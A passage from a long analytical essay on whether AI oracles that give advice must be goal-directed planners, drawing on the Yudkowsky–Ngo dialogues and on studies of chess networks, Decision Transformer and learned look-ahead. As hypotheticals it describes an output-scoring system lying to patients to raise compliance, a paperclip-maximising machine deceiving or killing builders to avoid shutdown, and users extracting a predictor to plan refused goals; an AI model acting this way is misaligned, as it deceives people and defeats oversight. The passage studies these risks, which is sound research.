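He also argued that a planner that could beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, because people had needed decades of research to get as good as they were. Korf's paper gives some reason to doubt this. He wrote that most of his ideas had already appeared elsewhere and that his contribution was to combine them. His search method dated from 1985, and other researchers had already used tables like his on a sliding-tile puzzle. A planner could come with such general methods built in. But someone still had to notice that the corner pieces gave a good estimate, and an oracle facing an unfamiliar problem would have to find an equivalent estimate for itself.

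### Questions that contain a search

Tallinn warned Karnofsky that even a harmless oracle would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a "trivial" master program that repeatedly queried it and acted on the answers. His example was a program that queries the oracle for the best data packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that turning his planner into a system that acts would probably be trivial.

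Finding the best packet to send would be trivial for a planner, but not for a predictor. A typical internet packet holds up to 1,500 bytes, so there are about 10³⁶⁰⁰ possible packets. If the oracle can only predict what a given packet would do, the master program will never get through them all. If the oracle can name the best packet, it is already a planner, and the master program only has to send the packet. Perfect prediction therefore produces plans only when there are few options to compare, or when there is some way to tell which unfinished plans are promising. The worry that any sufficiently good predictor is really a planner overlooks this condition.

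Limiting an oracle to factual questions for safety doesn't stop people from using it to get plans. An operator who blocks every question containing "should" would still allow "Does an opening code begin with 4?", and the answers to 90 such questions are enough to open the lock. A stricter operator might require every question to name a single course of action and ask only what would result.

But the lock's owner could ask, "What happens if I try every code in order, starting from 0000000000?" This question is descriptive because it leaves her nothing to choose. A full answer might be that the lock opens on her 4,071,938,227th try, from which she could work out that the code is 4071938226. An oracle with no other source of information would have to run through the same four billion codes to give that answer. This works for any goal whose achievement she can test, since she can always ask where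 a procedure that tries one plan after another would stop. The oracle could also reply that trying the codes would take her up to 317 years, which is just as true and requires no search.

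## The argument that an answerer of what-to-do questions is already a planner

No oracle can give the lock's owner a working code unless something, at some point, picked that code out of the ten billion possible ones. Some people who worry about oracles think all good advice is like this. They have made their case in essays, emails and chat logs rather than in a single proof, but it comes down to four premises:

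1. A useful answer to a prescriptive question picks one of the few plans that work out of a vast number that do not.
2. To do this reliably, for new goals and in new situations, a system has to select plans by their predicted consequences.
3. Selecting plans by their predicted consequences is goal-directed search.
4. Goal-directed search, together with the means to carry out its results, is an agent.

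If all four are true, an oracle that answers prescriptive questions reliably is an agent that lacks only actuators. "Search" here means generating or narrowing down candidate plans and choosing among them by their predicted outcomes. A "goal-directed" system chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it predicts from them.

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky contained versions of premises 1 and 4. He argued that a planner has too many options to check one by one and that its internal workings resemble an agent's. He defended premises 2 and 3 at greater length in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo.

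### How few plans work

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raymond Arnold reconstructs a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks him to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The list is astronomically long, and almost none of the plans work. An oracle asked for a cure has to find one that does. Wentworth thinks finding it is the hard part, whether the system can act or only write. He suspects people overlook this because they imagine an oracle printing 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable.

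They may imagine this because people only think of a tiny, favorable selection of the possible plans for curing cancer. An oracle that learned from human writing would inherit much of this selection, so half of its 100 plans might well sound reasonable. But researchers have followed many reasonable-sounding plans, and cancer still kills millions of people a year.

Premise 1 does not hold for every prescriptive question. For example, almost anything will cool a bowl of soup, including doing nothing. An answer can also leave out the hard part. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a short, high-level plan might be safer than a detailed one, Yudkowsky offered a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Ngo could follow this advice only if he already knew how to save the world. Yudkowsky thought a plan's danger depends on how hard it was to come up with, and this one took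 no effort. So the premise applies only to the extent that an answer supplies something the asker could not have worked out.

### What "reliably" has to mean

Suppose that every plan for some goal has ten steps with ten options at each, which makes ten billion possible plans, and that 100,000 of them work. A system that picks at random succeeds about once in 100,000 tries. To succeed nine times in ten, a system has to narrow the ten billion plans to a group in which nine in ten work. The largest such group has about 111,000 plans, so reaching it is equivalent to halving the options more than 16 times and keeping the right half each time. Yudkowsky had suggested a similar measure in *Dreams of Friendliness*, judging the strength of a selection process by how small a target it can hit.

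Premise 2 is plausible only if "reliably" covers goals that askers choose after the oracle is built, in situations that differ in ways that affect which plans work. Otherwise, someone could have prepared the answers in advance. Success must also mean that following the plan would achieve the goal, because an adviser such as an astrologer can reliably please people without knowing whether its plans work.

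Yudkowsky compared a book of regulations with a hunter-gatherer to explain to Ngo why prepared answers can't cover every situation. The world is complicated, so getting the same simple result in different circumstances can take very different actions. A hunter-gatherer who wants food looks around and works out what to do. A rule book that did as well would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". For example, if 30 yes/no facts about a patient all interacted to determine the best treatment, the book would need a rule for each of about a billion kinds of patient.

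The details of a problem usually don't all interact, which is why medical handbooks are useful. A doctor treating strep throat needs to know about a penicillin allergy and a few other things, and can ignore the rest. So premise 2 is weakest for common problems in which few facts matter, and strongest for problems in which many details matter at once and nobody has met the combination before.

Yudkowsky also argued that because a person can find food in very different environments, something inside the person must be selecting movements that lead to food. Otherwise, the result would change with the environment. This is a good reason to believe that a reliable adviser's plans have gone through some selection for their consequences. It doesn't show that the adviser predicts those consequences, or that the selection happens when someone asks for advice.

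Yudkowsky thought that cats probably don't imagine the future in any general way. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts many small parts of its brain, and the next time it does something closer to looking up a pattern. The actual consequences of past attempts have shaped its behavior. An AI might similarly give good advice without planning, through an amortized policy, a learned mapping straight from situation to action. This possibility is the most serious objection to premise 2.

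Yudkowsky meant premise 2 as a claim about the first systems that training is likely to produce, not as a strict necessity. When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that "very very little is universally necessary". He used the comparison of an AI that drives red cars. Somebody could in principle build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first good red-car driver to come out of training will almost certainly drive blue ones too. Wentworth expects something similar because he thinks choosing actions by their consequences is a fairly simple and effective way to achieve goals, so whatever achieves goals efficiently tends to approximate it.

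In November 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require forecasting consequences, noticing obstacles and looking for ways around them. But he expected AI systems to develop these abilities gradually, as long lists of shallow rules of thumb became less shallow, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change to real planning. If Shah is right, reliable advisers will differ in how much they plan, and there will be no particular success rate at which an adviser becomes a planner.

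### A time machine that makes paperclips

Yudkowsky's defense of premise 3 relies on an unusual use of the word "consequentialist". In ethics, a consequentialist judges actions by their results. Yudkowsky applies the word to anything that finds actions with high-scoring results or, in the earlier notation, an a for which U(f(a)) is high. To show that this need not involve explicit reasoning, he described to Ngo a machine that doesn't think at all.

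Suppose a malfunctioning time machine always prints whatever will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If an order for steel wire would lead to more paperclips than a poem, it prints the order. If its builders would switch it off when they saw the order, it prints something else, perhaps a message that reassures them or instructions that get them killed. The machine has no beliefs about its builders. Yudkowsky called it a fact about reality, rather than about the thing making paperclips, that a particular output leads to the most paperclips. Any process that is good enough at finding what leads to paperclips can therefore arrive at the same output.

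Yudkowsky had the idea while writing an unpublished story about a universe in which time travel cannot produce contradictions. Events in the story had to lead to the traveler going back. The people who built the time machine died because they would otherwise have stopped the journey. Yudkowsky said that this example, together with human intelligence and biological evolution, finally made the general notion of optimization clear to him. He did not think a superintelligence would match the time machine. The machine could in effect buy the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, which intelligence cannot do without rigging the draw.

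He applied the example to planners by saying that the work is consequentialist, even if the thing doing it is not. A plan is a path through time to some outcome, so producing one that succeeds is consequentialist work even if a time machine does it. Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, put this as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition."

Soares's example was a plan for founding a technology company that would make almost anyone who followed it rich. To work in so many different circumstances, the plan would need instructions for recognizing competitors, responding to them and recovering from setbacks. These would keep its follower on course towards wealth, whoever or whatever wrote the plan. Its parts would also have to fit together. If it told the founder to trade five oranges for two apples and later two apples for four oranges, she would lose an orange for nothing.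 Soares took from Yudkowsky the idea that a plan avoids such waste only to the extent that it behaves as if it had a single consistent set of preferences.

All this could be true of the plan whatever its producer is like. A book containing Soares's plan would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it wouldn't be a planner. The time machine would be more dangerous than the book because it would print a new plan as circumstances changed, but it doesn't search either, at least not by comparing predictions. These examples support the claim that powerful plans are dangerous wherever they come from, whereas premise 3 is about the system that selects them.

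### Ngo's question about the visual cortex

Ngo objected that the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, does something very impressive but seems to recognize patterns rather than search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought it plausible, though by no means certain, that the visual cortex does no searching or only small searches specific to vision. But he added that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex, and that other parts of a cat have to find the movements that catch the mouse.

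Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, as the visual cortex is about the objects it recognizes. One could imagine training a network on millions of situations and goals, each paired with a plan that worked. Given a new situation, the network would produce a plan without comparing outcomes.

Ngo guessed Yudkowsky would reply that people would have to train such a system by rating its plans, so it might learn to produce plans that get good ratings instead of plans that work. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be consequentialism, with human approval as the outcome. Even if training went perfectly, he said, the system would output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, which was all he meant by consequentialist. He compared asking for a planner without this property to asking for "nonwet water". To anyone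 who wanted plans that didn't aim at high-scoring outcomes, he would reply that the alternative is to lie on the ground twitching at random. Anyone who prefers some other result to that is already steering towards an outcome.

Part of this reply is right. "Do this to catch the mouse" is correct only if doing it would lead to a caught mouse, whereas "That is a mouse" is correct if there is a mouse, whatever happens after someone says so. A plan is good or bad because of its consequences, so a system can't be reliably right about plans unless its outputs depend somehow on what those consequences would be. Soares made the same point about a mental picture of a maze, which will match the maze only so far as the process that formed it was sensitive to where the walls are.

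But the visual cortex's output also depends very closely on the facts, such as whether there is a mouse, and Yudkowsky accepted that the cortex may not produce this output by listing the possibilities and scoring each one. In the same way, a network's plans could depend closely on their consequences without the network predicting any. The reply shows that a reliable planner must contain information about what leads to what, but not that the planner uses this information to generate and compare options, which is what "search" means in premise 3. If "consequentialist" describes only the work, Yudkowsky has made a non-consequentialist planner impossible by definition, and if it describes how the system works, he hasn't answered Ngo.

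Premise 3 is worded so that it is true more or less by definition, since selecting plans by their predicted consequences is search. The disagreement is therefore about premise 2, and whether reliable advice requires that kind of selection or only its results.

Ngo pressed a related point in a public discussion after the dialogue, parts of which appear in the November log of Ngo and Yudkowsky. He asked what surprising predictions the theory of consequentialism had made. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong test for such an idea. He said nobody judges calculus by whether it can predict the planets' motion on its own, and that the sensible question is how we know the planets move as a particular equation describes. Ngo answered that it's very clear how to apply calculus to planets, but he couldn't tell how to apply "consequentialism" outside a few special cases. He compared it to George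 Soros's theory of reflexivity, a broad idea about how investors' beliefs affect the markets they are betting on.

Yudkowsky's comparison fits premise 3, which is closer to a definition than to a discovery. But by his own standard, someone then has to find out whether a given oracle resembles the abstraction. That is an empirical question about what goes on inside the oracle, and it can't be settled with the examples of the time machine and the wetness of water.

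When Shah's summary said that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" had wanted its goal, Yudkowsky rejected the phrasing and said he would tell anyone stuck on the word "agent" to stop using it. His concern was that plans strong enough to transform the world are dangerous. Shah asked Soares whether a much more intelligent Soares could write a plan for helping an alien civilization that left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he would be capable of it, but not motivated. Shah concluded that the danger seems to depend on the motives of whatever produces the plan. Soares didn't dispute this directly. He said that aiming a powerful optimizer is the hard part, and granted that an optimizer that produced only correctable plans for whatever goal it received would mostly solve the problem. So even on Soares's view, the danger of a consequentialist plan depends partly on what its producer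 was aiming at.

### An older argument, about deciding how to think

Yudkowsky's agreement about the visual cortex is also relevant to his earlier argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* that every oracle, whatever kind of question it answers, needs goals for managing its own computation. For example, an oracle that became superintelligent by rewriting its own code would use such goals to choose which changes to make.

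Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* gives a more specific version as a hypothetical, in which somebody builds an AI that only estimates probabilities and never looks for the best course of action. The AI manages its own thinking badly because it can't choose its next thought by considering which one would help most. It either never becomes very capable or falls behind rival designs that can choose this way, which makes it "safe but useless, much like a rock".

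The argument is strongest when nobody yet has the evidence needed for an answer. If no one has ever tested the drug, the best way to find out what it does is to run a trial, and somebody has to choose the dose, the patients and the comparison group. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that designing an experiment is planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between competing hypotheses. An oracle that gathered its own evidence would therefore have to choose actions by their consequences, even if people asked it only descriptive questions, while an oracle that worked from records people gave it would not. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that did science only on observations it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that did active science.

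The argument from advice is stronger, for the kind of question it covers. A programmer can often replace decisions about how to think with a fixed routine. A weather program performs the same calculations in the same order every day, and A* picks the next town to examine by adding two numbers. Any goal A* has of examining promising towns first concerns only the order of its calculations. But a programmer can't remove the need for selection by consequences from "How do I get rid of this disease?", because the person is asking for an action that produces a particular result. Something must have separated the treatments that work from the ones that don't, even if it did so long before the question was asked.

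The two arguments also concern different outcomes. An oracle that manages its own thinking chooses what happens inside the computer. For example, it might consider the drug's effects on the liver before its effects on the kidneys because it expects to learn more that way. A planner that answers the disease question compares things that would happen to a patient. Goals about thinking become worrying if the system also prefers ways of thinking that involve the outside world, such as acquiring more computers. In one of the 2008 essay's disasters, an oracle fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. This requires an oracle that scores the state of the universe by how many answers it gives, since one that scores each answer by whether it is true would have no reason to do it.

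The older argument covers more questions, but it depends on the claim that no fixed routine could answer hard descriptive questions. The visual cortex may be a counterexample, since it answers "What am I looking at?" very well without any obvious planning. The claim may still be true of questions at the frontier of science, where most of the work is figuring out what to investigate.

### From planner to agent

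Arbital describes an agent as something that repeatedly observes the world, builds a model from its observations, forecasts the effects of possible actions, chooses among them by how well it likes those effects, and carries out its choice. A planner forecasts and chooses but leaves someone else to carry out the choice. Yudkowsky told Ngo that such a planner is only "one line of outer shell command" away from being dangerous, meaning that a programmer could use a single instruction to connect its output to something that executes it. This is the basis of premise 4.

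The page *Tools versus agents* uses Karnofsky's definitions to illustrate how small the step from tool to agent is. In its example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Karnofsky's tool and agent would score the plans by the same calculation, but only the agent would then carry out the higher-scoring one.

Whether the calculation is the same depends on what gets scored. In Arbital's notation, an agent scores a plan π by E[U | do(π)], the average value of U if it outputs π. The planning oracle scores it by E[U | do(π), people obey], the average value of U if it outputs π and people then follow it. Suppose a strict diet cures 90% of the patients who follow it, but only 20% of those advised to follow it do. A pill cures 60% of those who take it, and 80% of those advised to take it do. Patients who ignore the advice stay ill.

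| | Cured if everyone obeys | Share who obey | Cured in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Pill | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The planning oracle recommends the diet, and the system that scores its own outputs recommends the pill. A sensible doctor might choose the pill too. But a system that scores its outputs will also give higher scores to wording that makes more patients obey. If a frightening lie about the diet would get 70% of patients to follow it, the diet would cure 63% of patients, and the lie would get the highest score.

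Arbital warns that restricting an AI to a text channel does not make it the planning oracle. If the AI still scores its outputs by their effects, it is already an agent. Its text is its actuator, and its readers are part of the environment it is trying to change, so saying that it "lacks only actuators" understates its agency. Premise 4 is closer to right for the planning oracle. If a machine carried out every plan exactly, the condition that people obey would always be met, and the oracle's score would become the agent's score. The oracle would still need some way to observe the results and plan again, which premise 4 leaves out.

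Other objections concern different parts of the argument. The example of the experienced doctor who prescribes penicillin without comparing treatments challenges premise 2, as does an oracle that predicts what an expert would recommend and repeats it. Ngo's suggestion of a planner that deals only with hypothetical situations challenges premise 4, since that planner might search just as hard without trying to change the situation it is in. Karnofsky, who thought that having a person read the plan makes most of the difference, could accept all four premises and still deny that the conclusion is alarming.

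Ngo objected, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that the same reasoning applies to winning at chess. Very few sequences of moves beat a grandmaster, and chess programs find them by predicting the consequences of moves. A chess program with a robot arm to move the pieces would be an agent, but it still wouldn't be dangerous outside the game.

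## Good advice without search at the moment of asking

Chess is also a good test of premise 2, the claim that reliable advice for new goals and situations requires selecting plans by their predicted consequences. For decades, all strong chess programs chose moves by looking ahead through possible continuations. Several neural networks now play very well without doing this.

These networks are close to pure amortized policies, which map a situation straight to an action. Such policies are called amortized because training does the work of selecting actions once and spreads it over every later answer. Explicit search repeats that work each time someone asks.

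### Two ways to choose a move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show a position in which a small network, playing White against a person, could force checkmate in two ways. A knight check on the square h6 would win in three moves, and a knight check on d6 would win in five. A program that searches explicitly would:

1. List White's legal moves, of which a typical position has about 30.
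2. List Black's possible replies to each, then White's answers to each reply, and so on.
3. Score the positions at the ends of these lines, assuming that each side always picks its own best move.
4. Play the move with the best guaranteed result, which here is the check on h6.

The network does something much shorter:

1. Take the position and one legal move as input.
2. Return, in a single pass, a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances between 0% and 100%.
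3. Repeat this for the other legal moves, and play the one with the highest average.

The network never generates a reply by Black. It played the slower check on d6 because its training had given every forced mate the same top score. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may switch to a different winning line, and enough switching can turn a won game into a draw or a loss. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%.

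Strictly speaking, this network still searches one move deep. Listing the legal moves, predicting a result for each and choosing the best is Karnofsky's loop, with a list short enough to check in full. The network replaces only the search beyond the first move. A purer amortized policy would return a move directly, without comparing predictions.

### How search gets into the weights

The network learned its predictions from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimated winning chances and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained networks to reproduce the estimates. The largest had 270 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output. Whenever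 its estimate differed from Stockfish's, training shifted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After billions of corrections, the network could estimate in one pass what Stockfish had worked out by looking ahead.

Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube held an exact entry for every arrangement of the pieces they covered. The chess network has no such entries. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the network's training data, so it has to generalize, and its answers are approximate.

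Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead should take about ten points for each one the opponent takes. The largest network reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label for such networks. Online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and nobody has tested the networks in long games. Against other programs, the same network did much worse:

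| Program | Computation for each move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight network | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, a network combined with search | 400 simulated continuations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, free to divide its time | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

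The network rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it would score about one point in every twelve games against that version.

### Newer networks

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million weights on games in which Leela played itself and searched 600 positions for each move. When the network returns a move in one pass, without comparing predictions, it rates 2374, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and uses less than 2% as much computation per move. Its rating rises to 2466 when it scores every legal move and takes the best. A pure amortized policy has therefore overtaken the 2024 network, but search still improves it. Versions of Leela that combined search with networks of this design beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

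How much search adds depends on the network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network has a rating of 1658 when it plays its first choice without searching and 3251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

Miłosz and colleagues gave Monroe and colleagues' network positions with a forced mate, had it choose each move in a single pass, and counted a success only if every move kept the mate. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one move, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. After the first correct move of a five-move mate, a four-move mate remains, so if the sets of positions are comparable, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time.

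They also tried to improve the network by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points. A version they trained only on puzzles solved more puzzles than before but lost about 260 points in actual games. An adviser might likewise improve on the questions its developers test while getting worse at everything else. Nearly all the strength of these networks still comes from imitating slower programs that searched. However, other researchers have found signs that some of these networks look ahead within a single pass.

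### Paying in training or paying when asked

If selection can happen in training or at the time of the question, a developer can do more of one and less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting games. He then varied how much the programs searched during play.

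On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation played equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per move. This tradeoff held until the search had shrunk to a single position. At this rate, 100 times the training computation would replace a search of about 225 positions with no search.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggested the main difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

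Researchers have since looked for similar rates in language models, whose work at answering time consists largely of writing out their reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which relies partly on Jones, estimates that using ten times the computation at answering time often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training.

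*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the others' score (1.6 million rather than 111,300). This ratio is close to Jones's figure, but probably partly by luck, because the comparison used the best scores of existing models, which differ in many ways besides their training computation.

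Extra thinking time doesn't always make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which had used nine times the training computation of the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on another test, tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more.

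Developers can still choose, within limits, how much computation to do in training and how much after a question arrives. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models with more pre-training needed fewer tokens to solve the same number of problems. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends small models with unusually long training for developers who plan to generate many answers to each question. An oracle for common illnesses might do most of its computation in training because millions of patients will ask the same questions, while an oracle for one puzzling new disease might do most of it after the question arrives. Both could give equally good advice, so the quality of the advice alone doesn't show whether the oracle searched when someone asked.

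### Copying people who succeeded

An oracle can also answer a question about what to do by making a prediction about other people. Asked how to get rid of a disease, it could predict what people who got rid of the disease had done, and recommend that. This takes one prediction and no comparison of treatments.

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, does this with records of games and simulated robots. Each step in the records is labeled with the total reward still to come, and the network learns to predict the next action from the situation and the label. To get good play, a user enters a high reward as the label, and the network predicts the action that usually went with a high reward in the records.

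The method fails when success depends on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is poor advice for getting rich, even if most people who became millionaires overnight did it that way. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyze a small gambling game with three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the two gambles gives 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the records contain each action equally often, a third of the plays that earned exactly 1 came from that gamble. A network asked for a reward of 1 will therefore choose it a third of the time, for an average of (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or about −0.17. More records of the same kind would not help, because selecting the successes discards the plays where the same gamble lost.

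Paster and colleagues proved that, for goals that appear in the records, the method is reliable only if reaching the goal did not depend on chance. Their remedy groups the records in a way that ignores luck, then labels each record with its group's average reward. A network that learned from the new labels always took the safe payment. In the puzzle game 2048 it scored 0.81 out of 1, against 0.57 for the original method. But a group's average reward measures what a way of acting tends to lead to, so the remedy reintroduces selection by consequences when developers prepare the data.

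Goals that nobody has reached from a given starting point are a separate problem. Suppose one traveler went from a village to a station, and another went from a hotel through the same station to the airport. A planner can join these records at the station and send someone from the village to the airport. But a network that copies successful travelers has no example of that trip to copy.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a case in which Decision Transformer cannot always act optimally, even though nothing is random and the records include every action in every situation. The argument assumes that the network handles unfamiliar cases by blending familiar ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with methods that work backward from the goal, which can join halves of different recorded paths by passing the goal's value through the point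 the paths share.

If no one has ever recovered from a disease, the records contain no successful treatments to copy. A chess network can learn from a program such as Stockfish instead of from human successes, but Ruoss and colleagues think it is unlikely to play much better than its teacher. Medicine has no program that can try 15 billion treatments and record the results. So both ways of avoiding search are weakest on the questions people would most want an oracle to answer.

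### What the cat had already learned

Yudkowsky also answers examples of this sort with his cat, which looks up patterns that its past failures have tuned. Because of that history, the lookups all point toward a caught mouse, even if nothing in the cat is searching at the time. He conceded that this makes it harder to find the consequentialist parts of a cat by checking which parts of its brain are searching. In his account, a part of the brain that doesn't change when the cat misses a mouse is not part of the process.

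The chess network's history is documented and includes those 24 years of Stockfish computation. The doctor who prescribes penicillin for strep throat is a similar case, with medical research as the history.

This reply keeps part of premise 2 but gives up the part that the argument about oracles needs. Something had to select options by their consequences, but it could have been a chess engine, a clinical trial or a cat's history of missed mice. On questions close enough to its training, an oracle can give good advice without searching when asked. So it doesn't follow that the oracle is an agent lacking only actuators, because much of the selection happened in training, before the question arrived.

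It is still unclear how much safer a system is if it answers without search. Yudkowsky expected the most dangerous systems to be ones that someone could scale up, such as a program that searches more deeply when given more computers. An amortized policy can't be scaled up this way on its own, but anyone who can run it many times can add search to it. Search raised the rating of the chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* by 1,593 points without any change to its weights. Yudkowsky also thought explicit search was part of the reason humans, unlike cats, have spaceships.

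### Many goals require a model of the world

The chess networks pursue a single goal, but an oracle would have to serve whatever goals people brought to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a theorem about systems that can do this in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

Richens and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states, which the system can observe completely. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, there are at least two actions, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any system could have. They assume nothing about how the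 system works inside or how it learned.

They show that anyone who can give such a system goals and watch its choices can work out what each action is likely to lead to. If an action leads to some state with probability P, the estimate will be wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has a 50% chance of happening, a flawless system that handles goals of 51 steps gives that probability to within 10 percentage points, and one that handles 201 steps gives it to within 5. A system that handles 201 steps but succeeds only half as often as a flawless one gives it to within about 7.

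The proof uses goals that force a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a gardener will plant 100 seeds and asks an oracle whether to bet that at most 60 will sprout or that more than 60 will. If the oracle recommends betting on more than 60, the chance that a seed sprouts is probably about 60% or higher. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows the estimate. This procedure gets predictions from plans, the reverse of Karnofsky's loop.

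Richens and colleagues also proved that if every goal has to come true immediately after the first action, nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from even a perfect system's choices. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the system failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. The error shrank as the system learned to handle longer goals.

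An oracle fits this description if it recommends one step at a time, people carry out each step, and it is then told the result. If it advises well on many multi-step goals, it cannot be just a collection of tips, because its answers contain a predictor. A user who asked enough questions could extract the predictor and use it to search explicitly for plans, including plans for goals the oracle would refuse to help with.

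The theorem does not restore premise 2. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows a model of the world is encoded in the system's choices, not that the system uses the model to plan. The theorem would apply equally to a planner and to an amortized policy that gave equally good answers. Its assumptions also fit medicine poorly, since doctors often can't observe what is wrong with a patient, and no action leads back from death to any other state.

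## Whether trained game-playing networks search internally

Researchers have to look at what a network computes between receiving a position and returning a move to tell whether it is a planner or an amortized policy that chooses equally well. They have done this most closely for chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with networks that were not programmed to look ahead.

### What would count as evidence

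If a network looks ahead, its activity (the numbers it calculates at each layer) should contain information about later moves. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small program that predicts a later move from the activity. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information, or even that the network worked it out. The probe might have learned to guess later moves from the board position, as strong players often can. Careful studies therefore also train the probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights, to see how much worse it does.

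Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activity. If they replace the pattern for "this box will go left" with the pattern for "this box will go right", and the box goes right, the network was acting on that pattern. This doesn't show that the network compared the plan with others. It might have only one plan for each kind of situation, like the doctor who prescribes penicillin for strep throat.

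Some networks repeat the same calculation several times before each move, and researchers can increase the number of repetitions. Extra repetitions should help a network that searches more than one that simply looks up its move, but they can also help other procedures, so improvement alone does not show that a network is searching. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a network that solves Sudoku by repeatedly revising its answer. It sometimes failed puzzles with a single empty cell, and its answers tended to become correct in one step instead of improving steadily. Ren and Liu concluded that it was guessing. They raised its score on very hard puzzles from 55.0% to 96.9% by increasing the number and quality of its guesses.

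Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Some networks trained on easy mazes can solve harder ones, and earlier researchers had suggested that these networks learn a general method. Knutson and colleagues found ways such networks fail. Training on more varied mazes fixed some of the failures but did not make the networks better at harder mazes.

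### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about any one square.

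"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and keeps the ones that Leela's network solved but a much smaller network found hard, about 22,500. In one of them, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of that rook move.

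The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. A probe could read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues then made a small change to each board, such as moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that a weaker network would barely react to. While the network processed the original board, they replaced its activity for a single square with its activity for that square on the altered board.

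Doing this to the third move's destination (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the winning move by enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The replacement was made in a middle layer, before the network had settled on a move. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square would have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

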